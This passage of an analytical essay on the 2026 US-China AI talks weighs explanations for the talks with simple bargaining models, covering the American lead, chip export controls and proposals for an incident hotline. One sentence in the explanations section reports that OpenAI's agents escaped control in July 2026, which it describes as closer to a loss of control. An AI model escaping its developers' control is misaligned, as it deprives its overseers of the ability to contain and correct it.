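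Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda, which leaves room for a bilateral announcement. But the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs may take up most of the meeting.

### Did the American lead make talks possible?

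In May 2026 Bessent said the two governments could discuss AI because the United States was "in the lead". He added that the talks would not be happening if China were equally far ahead.

The models support part of this claim. A trailing side has more to gain from a parity deal, so the American lead gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. Being ahead can also make it easier for the United States to hold back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a side that is far enough ahead will match its rival's pause even if it has little fear of a disaster, while the side behind will do so only if it fears one a great deal. The United States might therefore choose to race if it were behind, and Bessent has said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

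However, nothing in the models suggests that a Chinese lead would rule out an agreement. In the earlier example, the United States has a race share of 0.6, China has 0.4 and the disaster risk is 0.1. Both countries accept any deal that gives the United States between 0.54 and 0.64. If we swap the two race shares, that range becomes 0.36 to 0.46, which is worse for Washington but just as wide.

Changing the lead alone cannot make a deal impossible. Suppose a leading China expected 0.7 from a race and saw no danger, while Washington expected 0.4 and put the risk at 0.1. China would need more than 0.7 from a deal and the United States more than 0.36. Those shares add up to 1.06, so no division could satisfy both. Bessent may believe that Chinese leaders would be this confident and unafraid if they were ahead, but that is a judgment about those leaders that does not follow from the size of the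 lead.

A guardrail deal depends even less on who leads, because both countries gain from the lower risk whichever is ahead. The 2026 talks were about guardrails, so this case matters most for his claim.

The American lead also cannot explain why American interest in talks disappeared and returned. The United States was ahead in 2024, when the two sides met in Geneva, in 2025, when the Trump administration let the dialogue lapse, and in 2026, when the same administration revived it. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, many Americans thought the lead had shrunk, yet the September summit produced more on AI than the May summit.

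Bessent also had a political reason to make the claim. He was using it to tell Americans that talking to Beijing was a sign of strength, at a time when Chinese commentators were calling the talks a sign of fear.

### What Beijing has asked for on chips

China has objected to American technology restrictions since before Geneva. In October 2023, Xi announced a governance initiative that opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the supply of AI components. Before the Beijing summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to seek easier access to American markets, lower tariffs, and relief from sanctions and export controls.

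Chip relief does not appear to be Beijing's main reason for discussing AI. When Washington asked for the incident channel in September, Beijing could have refused until the US eased its chip controls. It agreed even though the controls stayed in place and were not part of that discussion. Xi asked for safety cooperation again in November, three days after Washington had tightened the controls.

One plausible reason Beijing did not press harder is that it had already received some relief without giving anything in return. Brookings notes that Trump had weakened policies designed to impede China's technological progress and allowed sales of more advanced chips.

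The other reason is that Beijing can wait to raise the controls. A standing dialogue under the US Treasury, which also handles trade, gives it a place to do so later. It might reasonably expect to get more in return for an agreement that Washington wanted more than it wants a hotline.

### Which explanations fit the record

Almost everything the two governments have agreed on since 2024 is a guardrail deal. Signing one is weak evidence that a government would accept limits on its own AI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government willing to accept limits would sign a hotline agreement 95 percent of the time, and an unwilling one 90 percent of the time. An observer who started with even odds that the government was willing would raise that chance to only 51 percent after seeing it sign.

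A proposal to cap computing power would be far more informative. If willing governments made such a proposal 60 percent of the time and unwilling ones 5 percent of the time, seeing one would raise the same observer's estimate that a government is willing from 50 percent to 92 percent. Neither government has publicly proposed a cap in these talks.

The record is more useful for explaining why the two sides began talking when they did.

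| Explanation | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | China has a reason to seek equal terms | The lead lasted through 2025, when talks stopped |
| Expected trend | American worry about the gap grew in July 2026 | Nobody asked for a freeze |
| Short time horizons | Some American forecasts became much shorter in 2026 | The largest change came after the September agreement |
| Fear of disaster | Talks revived soon after Claude Mythos | Washington still refused limits |
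| Chinese wish for chip relief | Beijing has complained about the controls for years | It agreed to the channel without relief |
| Chinese wish for standing | Beijing's accounts stress equality | Trump was already treating China as a peer |
| American worry about non-state actors | It matches the narrow American agenda | It does not explain Beijing's interest |

Fear is the best explanation for why the talks restarted, but Claude Mythos mainly raised fear of misuse. The escape of OpenAI's agents was closer to a loss of control, but it came too late to explain the September dialogue, because OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, the same day Reuters reported that the dialogue was planned. The escape may have made both governments more serious about an incident channel they were already considering.

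A government that fears misuse does not need to slow its own laboratories. It can keep its best models closed, test them before release and ask its rival to do the same. Washington has done roughly this, so its behaviour is not evidence that it would accept a pause.

Beijing's wish for diplomatic standing best explains its wording. It announced the dialogue in May as an agreement between "two leading AI powers", and its officials have repeatedly used the language of equality since then. Brookings observes that Trump has consistently shown public respect for Xi and spoken of the two countries as a "G2". Beijing therefore gains recognition from each meeting while giving up almost nothing. It may also fear the technology, but outsiders can't distinguish the two motives when an agreement requires so little.

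Another reason Xi's calls for human control are weak evidence is that he made them to a president who had already ruled out strong regulation, so he could be fairly sure nobody would ask him to act on them. Trump's refusals are slightly stronger evidence because he had something to turn down, but he was mostly rejecting global rules. Nobody has publicly offered him a bilateral freeze that preserved the American lead, which he might find more attractive.

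### How analysts read the talks

Some American critics, including Dodge and Hochberg, suspect that China wants AI diplomacy in order to slow the United States. There is little evidence for this so far, since Washington sought the emergency channel and China has obtained no limit on American developers. The critics can reply that harmful negotiations begin with harmless dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander share that worry but support the meetings, on the condition that the talks never become an exchange of concessions. That condition would be a reasonable safeguard for anyone with that worry, but it would also prevent a freeze that Washington might one day want.

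Others would negotiate only from a position of strength, and they hope that tighter chip controls will widen the US lead and improve the terms that Beijing accepts. According to Asia Times, however, Chinese commentators expect more restrictions to push Chinese companies to build a self-sufficient industry. If they are right, tightening the controls would reduce Washington's leverage.

A third group thinks time is running out for a favourable deal. Kokotajlo admits that China would have less reason to accept Plan A if it caught up, which supports this view. The yardstick shows the possible loss from waiting when both governments agree about the trend and put the disaster risk at 0.1.

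| US race share | The least the US would accept | The most China would let the US have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A deal remains possible in every row, but the best terms available to the US get worse as its lead shrinks. People who expect the controls to work would read the table from the bottom up and advise Washington to wait. The two camps disagree mostly about which way the lead is heading.

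Specialists also disagree about whether an incident hotline, the modest deal already proposed, is worth having. A commentary on the Geneva talks in China-US Focus questioned its value because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, answer that the two militaries have kept up regular talks on safety at sea when the agenda was narrow and both saw some practical value in it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* likewise proposes using the channel routinely between emergencies, so that officials on both sides know how to work it.

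Some Chinese scholars suspect that Washington wants rules that would keep China in second place. New chip restrictions just before a summit make that suspicion understandable. One reply is that the current proposals treat the two countries equally. The incident-channel proposal, for example, would impose no enforceable commitments and give neither side an advantage. An analyst quoted in China Daily argued that cooperation on shared risks "is not a concession", comparing it to how Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks during the Cold War.

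The suspicion is more plausible for the American aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The leading American models are closed, while many of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. A rule against releasing powerful models openly would apply equally to both countries, but China would lose more foreign users and influence.

Suppose such a rule cut the disaster risk from 0.10 to 0.08 and moved 0.03 of the race share from China to the United States. The value of racing would then rise from 0.54 to about 0.58 for Washington (0.92 × 0.63) and fall from 0.36 to about 0.34 for Beijing (0.92 × 0.37). Even if Beijing believed the danger was real, it would refuse the rule unless Washington offered something to make up the difference.
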